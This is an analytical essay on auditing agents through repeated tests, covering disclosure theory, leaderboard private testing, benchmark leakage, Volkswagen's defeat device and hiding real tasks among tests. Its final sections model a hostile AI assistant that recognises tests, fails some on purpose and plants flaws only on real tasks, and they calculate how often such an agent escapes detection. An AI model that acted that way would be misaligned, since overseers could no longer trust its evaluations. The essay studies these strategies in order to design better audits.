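On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations,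 none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These additions extend the ladder in two directions, and the second makes audits less reliable. A program can usually check whether code works, but a person has to judge whether an evaluation is useful, and another person might disagree. An auditor that relies on such judgements will miss some false claims and reject some true ones, so it has less justification for a large fine after a single failure.

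## The right to refuse a test or withhold a result

An agent that can't or doesn't want to pass a test may be able to avoid it. The agent may have the right to refuse a single test, as when a supplier turns an inspector away on a particular day. It may have the right to take a test and withhold the result, as when a student sits an entrance exam three times and sends the university only her best score. It may also have the right to leave the process, which ends later tests and rewards.

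The auditor sees a refusal when it happens, but it often can't see a withheld result because it may not know that the agent took a test. It also sees an agent leave, but by then the agent may already have collected its reward.

### When silence gives the agent away

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that the right to stay silent can be worthless. Suppose abilities 1 to 5 are equally common, a free test reveals ability exactly, and the auditor rewards each agent according to its best estimate of that agent's ability.

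If everyone refused the test, the auditor would rate each refuser at the average, which is 3. The 4s and 5s do better by taking the test. The remaining refusers average 2, so the 3s take it too. That lowers the average to 1.5, so the 2s also take the test. Only the 1s still refuse, so the auditor knows that anyone who refuses is a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

The argument has several premises, and it can fail if any of them is false:

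- The agent can prove its ability, and the auditor knows that it can.
- Proving it costs nothing.
- Every agent wants to move the auditor's beliefs in the same direction, a condition that *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) traces to both Grossman and Milgrom.
- The auditor's response improves with every improvement in its estimate.
- The auditor draws the right conclusion from silence.

*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) credits Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) with showing what happens when disclosure is costly. If taking the test lowers the agent's payoff by the equivalent of 0.6 levels, a level-2 agent that takes it ends up with 1.4. It would get 1.5 by refusing along with the level-1 agents, so it refuses and the process stops there.

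Unravelling can also fail when the auditor has only a few possible responses, the case studied in *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022). Suppose a regulator can only approve or reject, and approves any agent whose expected ability is at least 3. If everyone refuses the test, the average ability is 3 and the regulator approves them all. An agent with ability 5 could prove it but would gain nothing, so agents with abilities 1 and 2 are approved too.

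*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) combines many such reasons for silence into a single cost or benefit of disclosure that only the agent knows, and derives necessary and sufficient conditions for unravelling.

### Agents with nothing to show

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considered agents who may have no result to disclose. An agent with a bad result can then pretend to have none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that unravelling fails in such models because an agent without evidence can't prove that it has none.

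Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a share *q* of agents have no result. The others withhold any result below a cutoff *x*. The silent agents then consist of a share *q* with an average quality of 1/2 and a share (1 − *q*)*x* with an average of *x*/2, so the auditor rates silence at

[*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*x*²/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*x*].

An agent whose result is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between showing it and hiding it, so this average must equal *x*. Solving for *x* gives

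*x* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*).

The total share of silent agents then works out to √*q*, and a share 1 − √*q* of them are hiding a result.

| Share of agents with no result | Cutoff below which agents withhold | Share of all agents who are silent | Share of silent agents hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

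If one agent in a hundred has a genuine excuse, then one in ten stays silent, and nine-tenths of the silent agents are hiding something. An auditor therefore can't ignore even a rare excuse. It can do better by making agents register each test before they run it. Once the auditor knows that a result exists, silence no longer has an innocent explanation and unravelling can resume.

Real auditors may also be too generous to silent agents. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act. Those expectations were accurate on average.

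In the running example, if the auditor always rates silent agents at 2.5, agents of ability 1 and 2 will stay silent, though their true average is 1.5. Repeated auditing could correct this mistake, but only if the auditor eventually learns the silent agents' abilities, which may never happen if they can stay silent in every round.

### Agents that want to look weak

If agents want a low rating and the test reveals ability exactly, unravelling starts with the weakest agents instead of the strongest. The auditor rates refusers at 3, so the 1s and 2s take the test to prove their weakness. The remaining refusers average 4, so the 3s take it, and then the 4s, until only the 5s refuse.

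Treating refusal as proof of strength doesn't work if the agent can fail the test on purpose. Suppose a regulator restricts systems it believes to be at level 4 or 5, and assumes that any system whose developer refuses a level-4 test is one of them. If every developer refused, three-fifths of the restricted systems would be below level 4. Their developers can avoid the restriction by taking the test and failing, but developers of level-4 and level-5 systems can do the same by failing on purpose. The regulator then restricts only the systems of developers who have another reason to refuse, such as protecting trade secrets, and learns nothing about the other systems.

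The auditor learns more from a refusal when the system can't easily fail the test on purpose. A developer with a weak model could agree to Taylor and colleagues' training on a correct answer to show that its model has little hidden ability, which would restart the unravelling, beginning with the weakest models. But such training can also improve honest models, so a developer might refuse for fear of a false accusation.

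### Taking the reward and leaving

The right to leave is most useful to an agent that exaggerates. Suppose claiming an ability of 5 brings an immediate bonus of 10. The agent takes a level-3 test now and a level-5 test next round, with a fine of 40 for failing. An agent of ability 3 can claim 5, pass the first test, collect the bonus and leave. Even a fine of 400 wouldn't deter it, because it leaves before the test it could fail.

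In Laffont and Tirole's model, a first-period payment large enough to overcome the ratchet effect also attracts inefficient firms. These firms follow a strategy Laffont and Tirole called "take the money and run", bearing the extra cost of meeting the contract's terms for one period and quitting before the second.

The auditor can prevent this by paying the bonus only after the agent passes the harder test. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 11.11 next round is worth 10 today to an honest agent of ability 5, which is sure to pass, and an agent of ability 3 can't earn it. Alternatively, the auditor could pay 10 immediately but require a deposit of 10, which it returns after the agent passes. In both cases, an honest agent has to wait for its money and trust the auditor to pay. Laffont and Tirole's regulator can't make binding promises about the second period, so it can't use this solution.

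Leaving is less attractive when honest agents earn income in later rounds. In the earlier example with five tests in rising order, an agent of ability 3 that claimed to be a 5 gained 2.71 over three rounds before failing the fourth test. If it can leave before that test, it avoids any fine but gives up two rounds of honest income. Discounted to the start, those two rounds are worth 1.385 times the income per round, so lying and leaving is unprofitable if an honest agent earns at least 1.96 a round.

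### Tests that nobody requested

Patients in the United States who are waiting for a liver from a deceased donor get higher priority as they become sicker. Transplant centres must update each patient's score on a schedule, from every seven days for the sickest group to once a year for the least sick, and may also do so early. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez (2026), in *When to Request Evidence?*, cite administrative records showing that centres promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority but tend to wait until the deadline to report changes that lower it.

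Their model has two rounds. At the end of the second, the auditor decides whether to give the agent a liver. The agent always wants it, but the auditor wants to give it only if the patient has high priority then. A patient's priority usually stays the same from one round to the next. A test reveals the current priority at a cost to both sides. The agent sometimes learns the priority without a test, for example after a medical emergency. The agent can hide a result but can't falsify one.

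If tests were moderately expensive and the auditor ignored the agent's incentives, the auditor would request no test in the first round, and would request one in the second only if the agent had reported nothing in the first. The agent could exploit this by taking an unrequested test in the first round. It would report a good result to avoid a further test and stay silent about a bad one, since the auditor couldn't tell that a test had taken place.

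Suppose 70% of patients start with high priority, and priority persists 90% of the time. The agent learns the state without a test 20% of the time. It values the liver at 1, and a test costs the agent 0.12 and the auditor 0.16. Under Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez's formulas, an agent that waits for a request gets the liver 66.9% of the time, while one that tests early and reports only good news gets it 70.6% of the time. The early test raises the agent's payoff, net of testing costs, from 0.573 to 0.586.

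The best policy in this example is to request a second-round test after good news or silence, but not after bad news. An early good result no longer secures the liver, so an agent that tests early gets 0.432 on average, compared with 0.542 if it waits. Requesting a test after good news doesn't give agents a reason to hide it, as it easily could otherwise, because staying silent leads to the same test.

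When tests cost the agent nothing, the model gives a stricter rule that if the auditor doesn't request a test in the second round, its decision can't depend on anything the agent volunteers in that round. Otherwise, the agent would always test and disclose only what helped it. An AI developer that can repeat an evaluation cheaply is close to this case, so an auditor should give little weight to a good score it didn't request unless it can see the other attempts.

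The proofs cover only two rounds and an auditor that commits to its policy. The transplant records show selective reporting, but not how well the proposed schedule would work. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez suggest shorter update intervals after a patient's priority rises.

### Missed drug tests

Anti-doping authorities need to test athletes without notice, so an athlete may miss a test by accident or on purpose. Under the 2021 World Anti-Doping Code and its testing standard, athletes in a registered testing pool must say where they will be for a 60-minute slot each day. Three missed tests or filing failures, in any combination, within twelve months are a violation. The ban is normally two years but can fall to one if the athlete was less at fault. The American sprinter Christian Coleman missed the Tokyo Olympics because of such failures, although he had not failed a drug test.

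An athlete who meets the tester and refuses to give a sample normally faces a four-year ban, the same as for intentional doping. If refusal brought a shorter ban, a doped athlete would do better to refuse.

The authorities treat missed tests more leniently because honest athletes sometimes oversleep or get stuck in traffic. To illustrate the trade-off with invented rates, suppose testers attempt six tests a year, and honest athletes miss 5% of them while evasive athletes miss a third.

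| Missed tests needed for a violation | Share of honest athletes who reach it in a year | Share of evasive athletes who reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 91% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 65% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 32% |

The three-test rule protects honest athletes well but lets most of these evaders through. An evader can improve their chances further by missing two tests when a sample would be most incriminating, then staying available until the first miss expires. Testers can make those misses less useful by returning soon afterwards, while the drug may still be detectable.

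### Private tests on AI leaderboards

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) ranks AI models by showing users answers from two anonymous models and asking which they prefer. It also lets developers test unreleased models privately. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private models that Meta tested in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. A developer could test many variants, release the one that scored best and keep the weaker scores private.

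Some of the resulting advantage is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was within the expected statistical noise. That is a fair answer to any suggestion that Arena had misjudged the copies, but a developer exploits the same noise when it tests several variants and publishes only the highest score.

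The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues gave inconsistent figures from their simulations, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary but about 50 points from 20 in their main text. LMArena objected that the simulated spread between variants was arbitrary, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) projects a gain of 10 points at 3,464 votes, using 27 variants as its reference.

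On average, the top-scoring of 27 equally good variants will score about 2 standard errors too high, and the top-scoring of 50 about 2.25, so these last two estimates both imply a standard error of around 5 points. This agreement makes the smaller figures look more credible as a measure of luck alone.

A developer may also find a variant that really is better, which LMArena considers a legitimate use of its service. Suppose the true quality of 27 variants has a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5. The highest score will be about 22 points above the variants' average true quality. About 18 of those points reflect real quality, and the other 4 or 5 are luck, which the winner should lose in a fresh test.

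Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, including those for private variants, and limit each developer to a small number of variants, such as three at a time. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. LMArena, which had its own reputation to defend, said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to all developers. It promised to mark some scores as provisional until enough people had voted on the released model.

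Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated April 2026) still lets developers test several unreleased variants and see the results privately. A score based on votes cast before release stays preliminary until Arena has collected enough new votes. Developers using Arena's early-release option must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they intend to release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will finish the test and publish the score.

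The fresh votes work like Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez's second test after good news. They remove a lucky gain more slowly if Arena keeps the old votes. For example, if a model gained 11 points by luck from 3,000 votes and Arena adds 2,000 new ones, about 6.6 points of the gain will remain. Scoring the model only on new votes would remove the bias immediately.

Readers of a leaderboard usually can't tell how many variants a developer tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden attempts there could have been before luck became a plausible explanation for a published lead. That number depends on how similar the variants are. Near-copies tend to make the same mistakes, so trying many of them is less likely to produce a high score by luck than trying independent variants. In the paper's scenarios, 27 related variants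 are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent ones.

Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed questions instead of votes. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing even assuming no hidden attempts. The third-ranked model's lead was convincing under that assumption, but would not be if its developer had tried three or more variants.

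Even when every result is published, a developer can enter several copies of a model and benefit from whichever scores highest by chance. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that this can help a developer under Arena's ranking method. They propose asking developers to rank their own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest score among them.

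Suppose a developer enters identical copies A and B and ranks A first. If B scores higher by luck, both get A's score. The extra copy gives the developer almost no advantage, as long as the developer ranks the copies before knowing their scores. Hays and colleagues prove that any remaining gain shrinks as the number of votes grows. Their model doesn't include private testing, so a developer could still test a batch privately and choose its entry from that batch.

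### What a refusal should cost

Some agents have good reasons to refuse a test, even though an auditor could avoid many of these problems by making every test compulsory and every result public. The whereabouts rules require athletes to disclose where they will be every day, and a close inspection of an AI system may expose its developer's trade secrets. Some tests are dangerous, such as one that asks a model for instructions for making a pathogen. Others are inaccurate enough that an honest agent has reason to fear them.

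A right to leave also limits how harshly an auditor can treat honest agents. Suppose taking part is worth 3 per round to an honest agent before any fines, the auditor tests one agent in five, and a tenth of tested honest agents fail by mistake. Honest agents would then be better off leaving if the fine were above 150. To use larger fines without driving them away, the auditor has to make its tests more accurate.

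The mildest response to a refusal is to give the agent no credit for what it hasn't proved. A supplier that refuses a level-4 test keeps the rating of 3 it has already earned. This works if the auditor tests every supplier that wants the higher rating and pays nothing extra until they pass. If the auditor pays first and tests only some of them, a liar can keep the higher rating until it is selected for a test and then refuse.

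In that case the auditor has to penalize refusal. If exaggerating gains 10 and the auditor tests one agent in five, the penalty must be at least 50 to remove a liar's expected gain. Honest agents will sometimes incur the penalty too. If they have to refuse one test in twenty, they lose an average of 0.2 × 0.05 × 50 = 0.5 per round.

Testing more often doesn't reduce this burden. If the auditor tests half the agents, the charge can fall to 20, but honest agents pay it more often and still lose 0.5 per round. The auditor can reduce their loss by waiving the charge for excuses it can verify, such as a hospital admission. It can also offer another test of the same difficulty, which an agent that refused for privacy or safety reasons may accept, or a later date for an agent that was ill. But a later date gives a dishonest agent more time to prepare, which is especially useful if it already knows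 what is on the test.

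## Leaked tests: known questions, known dates and recognisable tests

Tests work against exaggeration only if the agent can't prepare a false performance for them. Leaks let it prepare, and repeated auditing makes leaks hard to avoid because each round shows the agent more of the auditor's tests.

### Questions that come up again

An auditor has 200 level-5 questions and draws 20 at random each round. An agent that remembers every question and looks up the answers afterwards knows a tenth of the pool after one round. Each later round adds, on average, a tenth of what it doesn't yet know, so after *n* rounds it knows 1 − 0.9ⁿ of the pool. The table is for an agent of ability 3 that can answer 40% of the level-5 questions it hasn't seen.

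| Rounds completed | Share of the pool the agent knows | Expected score on the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% |
| 1 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 41% | 65% |
| 10 | 65% | 79% |
| 20 | 88% | 93% |

If the pass mark is 75%, the agent's expected score exceeds it after nine rounds, although its ability hasn't changed. Agents that share what they have seen reach the pass mark much faster. Ten suppliers, each facing a separate draw, will together see 65% of the pool in the first round.

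The auditor can prevent repeats by retiring each question after one use, but the pool then lasts only ten rounds unless the auditor writes 20 new questions a round. Replacing only ten of the 20 used questions each round halves the writing, but the share of questions that the agent knows then settles at about half. On a test with ten known questions and ten new ones, the agent needs only five of the new ones to pass, and it will get them 37% of the time. On a completely new test, it would pass about once in 600 attempts.

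Escalation makes this worse, because hard questions cost more to write and evaluators have fewer of them. An evaluator with only five tasks at the top of its range, as METR had in January 2026, can't retire one after every use.

### Learning from scores alone

Test scores can reveal information about the answers even if the questions stay secret. Suppose an agent can take a test of 200 yes-or-no questions as often as it likes, seeing only its total score each time. Without reading the questions, it submits 200 sheets of random answers. It reverses every answer on any sheet that scores below half, then answers each question by majority vote among the sheets. Each sheet provides only slight evidence about the right answers, but combining all 200 gives an average score of about 79%.

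In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt describe an attack of this kind on machine-learning competitions with public rankings. Under their rule, the organiser announces a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The competitor then learns nothing from most random submissions. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best announced score grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. However, small but real improvements go unreported.

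*The Reusable Holdout* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, describes a more general method for researchers who keep checking ideas against the same reserved data. The researcher has an open data set and a hidden one. For each query, a program compares the answers from both sets. If the two answers roughly agree, it returns the one from the open set, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden set. If they disagree, it returns the hidden set's answer with random noise added and counts the query against a limit. An auditor could do the same with published practice questions and a secret exam.

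The protection lasts for only a limited number of attempts. With *n* hidden questions and exact scores, a determined agent can make the scores meaningless in roughly *n* attempts, as in the example above. Adding noise raises the safe number of attempts to closer to *n*², though the constants matter a good deal for a short test. Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman proved in 2015 that, given standard assumptions in cryptography, no computationally efficient method can do much better in the worst case. None of these methods helps if the agent has seen the questions.

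### SWE-bench Verified

AI developers have recently had to deal with that problem on SWE-bench Verified, one of their most widely used tests. It has 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. A model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its solution. The projects and their repairs are public, so a developer that trains a model on public code may train it on the answers.

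OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of whether models had memorised the benchmark's problems. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over as many as 15 turns per problem, trying different ways to get them to recall it. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the task for some problems, and Gemini did so for one problem after seeing only its identification number. OpenAI published examples without giving the share of problems each model had memorised, so the audit shows that the leak exists but not how much it raised any model's score.

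The same audit found a second fault that makes leaked answers more useful. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for fixes for different bugs. Even a capable model will usually fail such a problem unless it has memorised the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its reasoning for one of them it recalled the software release that introduced the required parameter.

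The flawed problems work out to about 82 of the 500, or 16%. If nobody could solve them honestly, an honest model could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room for real progress to show.

All of this can happen without anyone cheating, which matters for the choice of penalty. A low score on fresh questions after a high score on old ones shows that the old score was too high, but not that the developer knew. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

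### When the auditor should announce the test

Edward Lazear argued in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) that whether secrecy helps an auditor depends on how strong its threat of punishment is. If fines are high, police who can watch only a few stretches of road may deter speeding everywhere by hiding. If fines are low, hidden police deter nobody, and they would do better to announce where they are and at least slow the traffic there.

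The same reasoning applies to an exam. Suppose the exam covers one of five topics, and each topic takes a student 10 units of effort to learn. If the penalty for failing is 60 units and the topic is secret, skipping a topic carries an average penalty of 60 / 5 = 12, so the student learns all five. If the penalty for failing is 40, the average falls to 8 and the student learns none. If the examiner then announces the topic, the student learns that one. A shortlist of three topics works better still, because skipping any of them carries an average penalty of 13.3, so the student learns all three.

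Lazear's examiner wants students to learn or drivers to slow down, whereas an auditor wants to know whether a claim is already true. Announcing the topic is much less useful for the auditor's purpose, because a student who passes after studying only the announced topic has shown nothing about the other four.

An auditor can announce how thoroughly it will check without revealing what it will check. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model a company that must remove people's data from its AI systems on request, and an auditor that chooses how many checks to run. Removing data properly makes the system worse, so the company is tempted to do it half-heartedly. They prove that the auditor gets more compliance for its money by disclosing the number of checks in advance than by keeping it secret, because the company has to plan around a number the auditor has publicly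 fixed. The one-round condition already assumed this kind of commitment.

### Publishing the stress-test models

Banking supervisors have to decide whether to keep their tests secret. Each year the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, uses its own models to estimate how much the largest banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. It then sets how much capital each bank must hold based on the results.

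If a bank knows the models, it can exploit their mistakes. For example, two kinds of loan might both lose 8% in a real crisis, while the models predict 5% for the first and 8% for the second. A bank that moved $100 billion from the second kind to the first would cut its predicted losses by $3 billion without becoming any safer.

Secrecy can also discourage lending that would benefit the public, as Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams show in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. A bank that can't predict how the regulator will treat a loan may not make it, for fear of failing the test. The regulator can offset this by making the secret test easier. Even then, some disclosure may be best, for instance when a capital shortfall would do little damage.

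The Federal Reserve has moved towards disclosing its stress tests. In October 2025 it released the equations, variables and coefficients in its models, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. It also proposed to publish draft scenarios by 15 October, invite comments for at least 30 days, and publish the final scenarios by 15 February of the test year (summarised by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). The board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

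TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, describes the Fed's main changes. The Fed will ask for public comment each year on its scenarios and on any important change to its models. It will test banks with large trading operations against two market shocks instead of one and count the worse result, which should make it harder to arrange a portfolio around a single scenario. From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results. The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half. Averaging alone would halve the swings if results varied independently from year to year.

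Michael Barr, a board member who had opposed the plan from the start, cast the dissenting vote. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would game the published models and that the tests would become too optimistic. He also expected public consultation to make the models slow to change, and by February 2026 he thought this was already happening. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) objected that the board was keeping banks' capital buffers at outdated levels when it could have recalculated them from that year's test. His prediction about gaming will take longer to check, since the first test under the new rules is due in 2027.

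A test that is slow to change is a particular problem for an auditor that plans to escalate. Agents adapt to a published test every year, but the auditor must consult them before it can introduce a harder one.

### Inspections on known dates

For many years, a large share of the monitors that measure fine particles in American air took a sample only every sixth day, on a calendar published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou used daily satellite readings to compare pollution around these monitors on sampled and unsampled days, and found it about 1.6% lower on sampled days. Weekends can't explain the difference, because the sampling day falls on a different day of the week each time.

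The average gap of 1.6% may be small because a monitor picks up pollution from everyone nearby, and most drivers and households have no reason to care about the sampling calendar. The gap was larger where a city was in danger of breaking the legal limit. Cities also issued more public warnings about air quality on sampled days, which suggests that local governments contributed to the gap.

Knowing the audit date helps an agent that can change its behaviour quickly and change it back. Suppose a supplier saves 4 a month by skipping safety checks and loses 60 if an inspector finds out. If the inspector comes in any given month with probability one in twelve, the expected loss is 5 a month and skipping doesn't pay. If the inspector always comes in December, the supplier skips the checks for the other eleven months and saves 44. A builder who saves money on foundations doesn't benefit in this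 way from knowing the date, because the foundations will still be weak in December.

Regular inspections have the advantage of keeping the auditor's information reasonably fresh. An inspection soon after a clean one reveals little. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (2020), Felipe Varas, Iván Marinovic and Andrzej Skrzypacz study a firm whose quality drifts between good and bad depending on its effort. If the auditor cares only about keeping the firm working hard, it should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment. If it also values the information for its own sake, the best schedule may be regular, or may have a fixed period without inspections, after which the next one comes at a random time.

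### When the agent can dodge an inspection

A model closer to the problem of honest disclosure produces a similar schedule. In *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities*, Wang, de Véricourt and Sun (2024) consider an agent that may discover a fault at any time and would rather hide it than pay for the repair. The agent can also pay to make audits less likely to find the fault, for example by falsifying forms. The auditor can inspect, punish concealment, and offer to cover part of the repair cost if the agent reports the fault. Levi's treats its suppliers in roughly this way, ending the contract if it catches a supplier hiding a problem but helping to solve a problem that the supplier reports.

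Wang and colleagues prove that the auditor's best policy gets the agent to report the fault as soon as it appears. The policy runs in cycles. At the start of each cycle, the auditor pays a generous share of the repair cost, and the agent's share then rises over time.

The agent reports early because the share rises. With a discount factor of 0.9, paying 45 now is as good as paying 50 next round, so an agent whose share rises from 45 to 50 gains nothing by waiting. The share can't keep rising, because the agent will evade an audit if that costs less than owning up. Once the share reaches that limit and stays at, say, 50, waiting a round saves the agent 5. The auditor must offset this saving with a constant risk of inspection, so it inspects after a random delay. If it finds nothing, the cycle starts again.

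Fixed dates are best only when evasion is costly and unreliable and the agent couldn't afford the repair by itself. The analysis also gives a reason to be careful with fines. In the one-round condition, a larger fine always allows fewer audits, but when the agent can pay to avoid detection, a fine larger than the cost of evading may lead it to evade instead of being honest.

### Recognising the test

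Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of an agent that could tell when it was being tested. Official emissions tests took place in a laboratory and followed a published driving pattern. Software in the cars detected that pattern from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and switched on the full emissions controls. On the road, where the software did not detect a test, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

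Engineers installed that software on purpose, but the same result can come about without anyone planning it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers evolved simple digital organisms and tried to remove those that copied themselves too fast. They measured the copying rate in particular test periods, and the organisms evolved to copy slowly in those periods and fast at other times.

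An agent that always recognises a test and cares only about what happens outside it can pass every time, so its results are no evidence of how it will behave afterwards. They still show that it can do at least as well as it did on the test.

### Hiding one real task among the tests

Unlike a bank supervisor, an auditor of AI systems can run many copies of the same system, or reset it after each task, so that the system has no memory of earlier tests. If the tests also look exactly like real work, the system can't tell whether it is being tested. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, work out what the auditor gains from this.

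In the simplest case, an agent goes through *N* tests and gets a real task only if it behaves well in all of them. It gains only by misbehaving on the real task. Because it can't tell the tasks apart, it has to use the same probability *x* of misbehaving on each one. The chance that it reaches the real task and misbehaves there is

*x*(1 − *x*)ᴺ,

which is highest when *x* = 1/(*N* + 1).

| Tests | Agent's best chance of misbehaving per task | Chance that it passes every test | Chance that it passes and then misbehaves |
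|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 10% | 39% | 3.9% |
| 99 | 1% | 37% | 0.37% |

About 37% of these agents go uncaught however many tests the auditor runs. The tests work by making the agents so cautious that they rarely misbehave, even on real tasks.

Kovařík and colleagues show how badly an auditor can go wrong by ignoring this. They imagine a company that runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant before using it 10,000 times. The company initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to be trustworthy or secretly hostile. If a hostile assistant planted security flaws at a fixed rate of 1%, it would almost never pass, so a clean record would leave less than a 1 in 20,000 chance that the assistant is hostile. But a strategic one would plant flaws in only about 1 in 1,000 tasks. It would pass 37% of the time, so a clean record would leave a 27% chance that the assistant is hostile.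 A hostile assistant that passed would go on to plant ten flaws on average.

These results depend on how much the agent values doing the real task properly. The next table uses nine tests and one real task. Misbehaving on the real task is worth 1 to the agent, and never getting it is worth 0.

| Value to the agent of behaving well on the real task | Best chance of behaving well per task | Chance that it passes every test | Chance that it passes and then misbehaves |
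|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 45% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| −0.1 | 82% | 16% | 3.0% |
| 0 | 90% | 39% | 3.9% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 3.2% |
| 0.1 or more | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The most dangerous agent in this table is indifferent between doing the job properly and not getting the job. An agent that hates behaving well reveals itself, and one that mildly likes behaving well always does so. Chen and colleagues focus on agents that would rather do nothing than behave well, and prove that the auditor can catch almost all of them by running enough tests.

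An auditor that can't erase the agent's memory can keep it unsure which task is real by randomly varying the number of tests. If the number of tests before the real task is equally likely to be anything from zero to nine, an agent that misbehaves on its first task has a one-in-ten chance that the task is real. That is more than twice the 3.9% above, but the auditor runs only half as many tests on average. The auditor must also promise to give the agent the real task without any tests one time in ten, and it may not want to keep that promise.

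### Partial recognition

In the ideal case, tests look exactly like real work, but a more realistic agent sometimes notices a clue, such as an implausible customer name in a test or a genuine payment in a real task. Chen and colleagues analyse a version in which the agent either learns for certain whether a task is a test or learns nothing. It behaves well when it knows it is in a test and misbehaves when it knows the task is real, so the question is what it does when unsure. The table applies their formula to nine tests and an agent that is indifferent between behaving well and not getting the task.

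| Chance that a test gives itself away | Chance that the real task does | Chance of behaving well when unsure | Chance that the agent passes every test | Chance that it passes and then misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 39% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 0 | 80% | 39% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 0 | 0% | 39% | 39% |
| 0 | 5% | 95% | 61% | 6.1% |
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

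When the agent can recognise nine in ten tests, it treats a lack of clues as a sign that the task is real, and misbehaves. The auditor can fix this by running more tests. With 99 tests, about ten will be convincing, and the chance of harm falls to 3.7%.

Running more tests does not help if the agent may recognise the real task. An agent with a 10% chance of recognising the task can behave perfectly until it does, so the auditor will never catch it. With 99 tests, the agent is even more willing to wait, and a 1% chance of recognising the real task is enough to make it behave perfectly in every test. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that the usual instinct to run more tests depends on assumptions about what the agent can notice.

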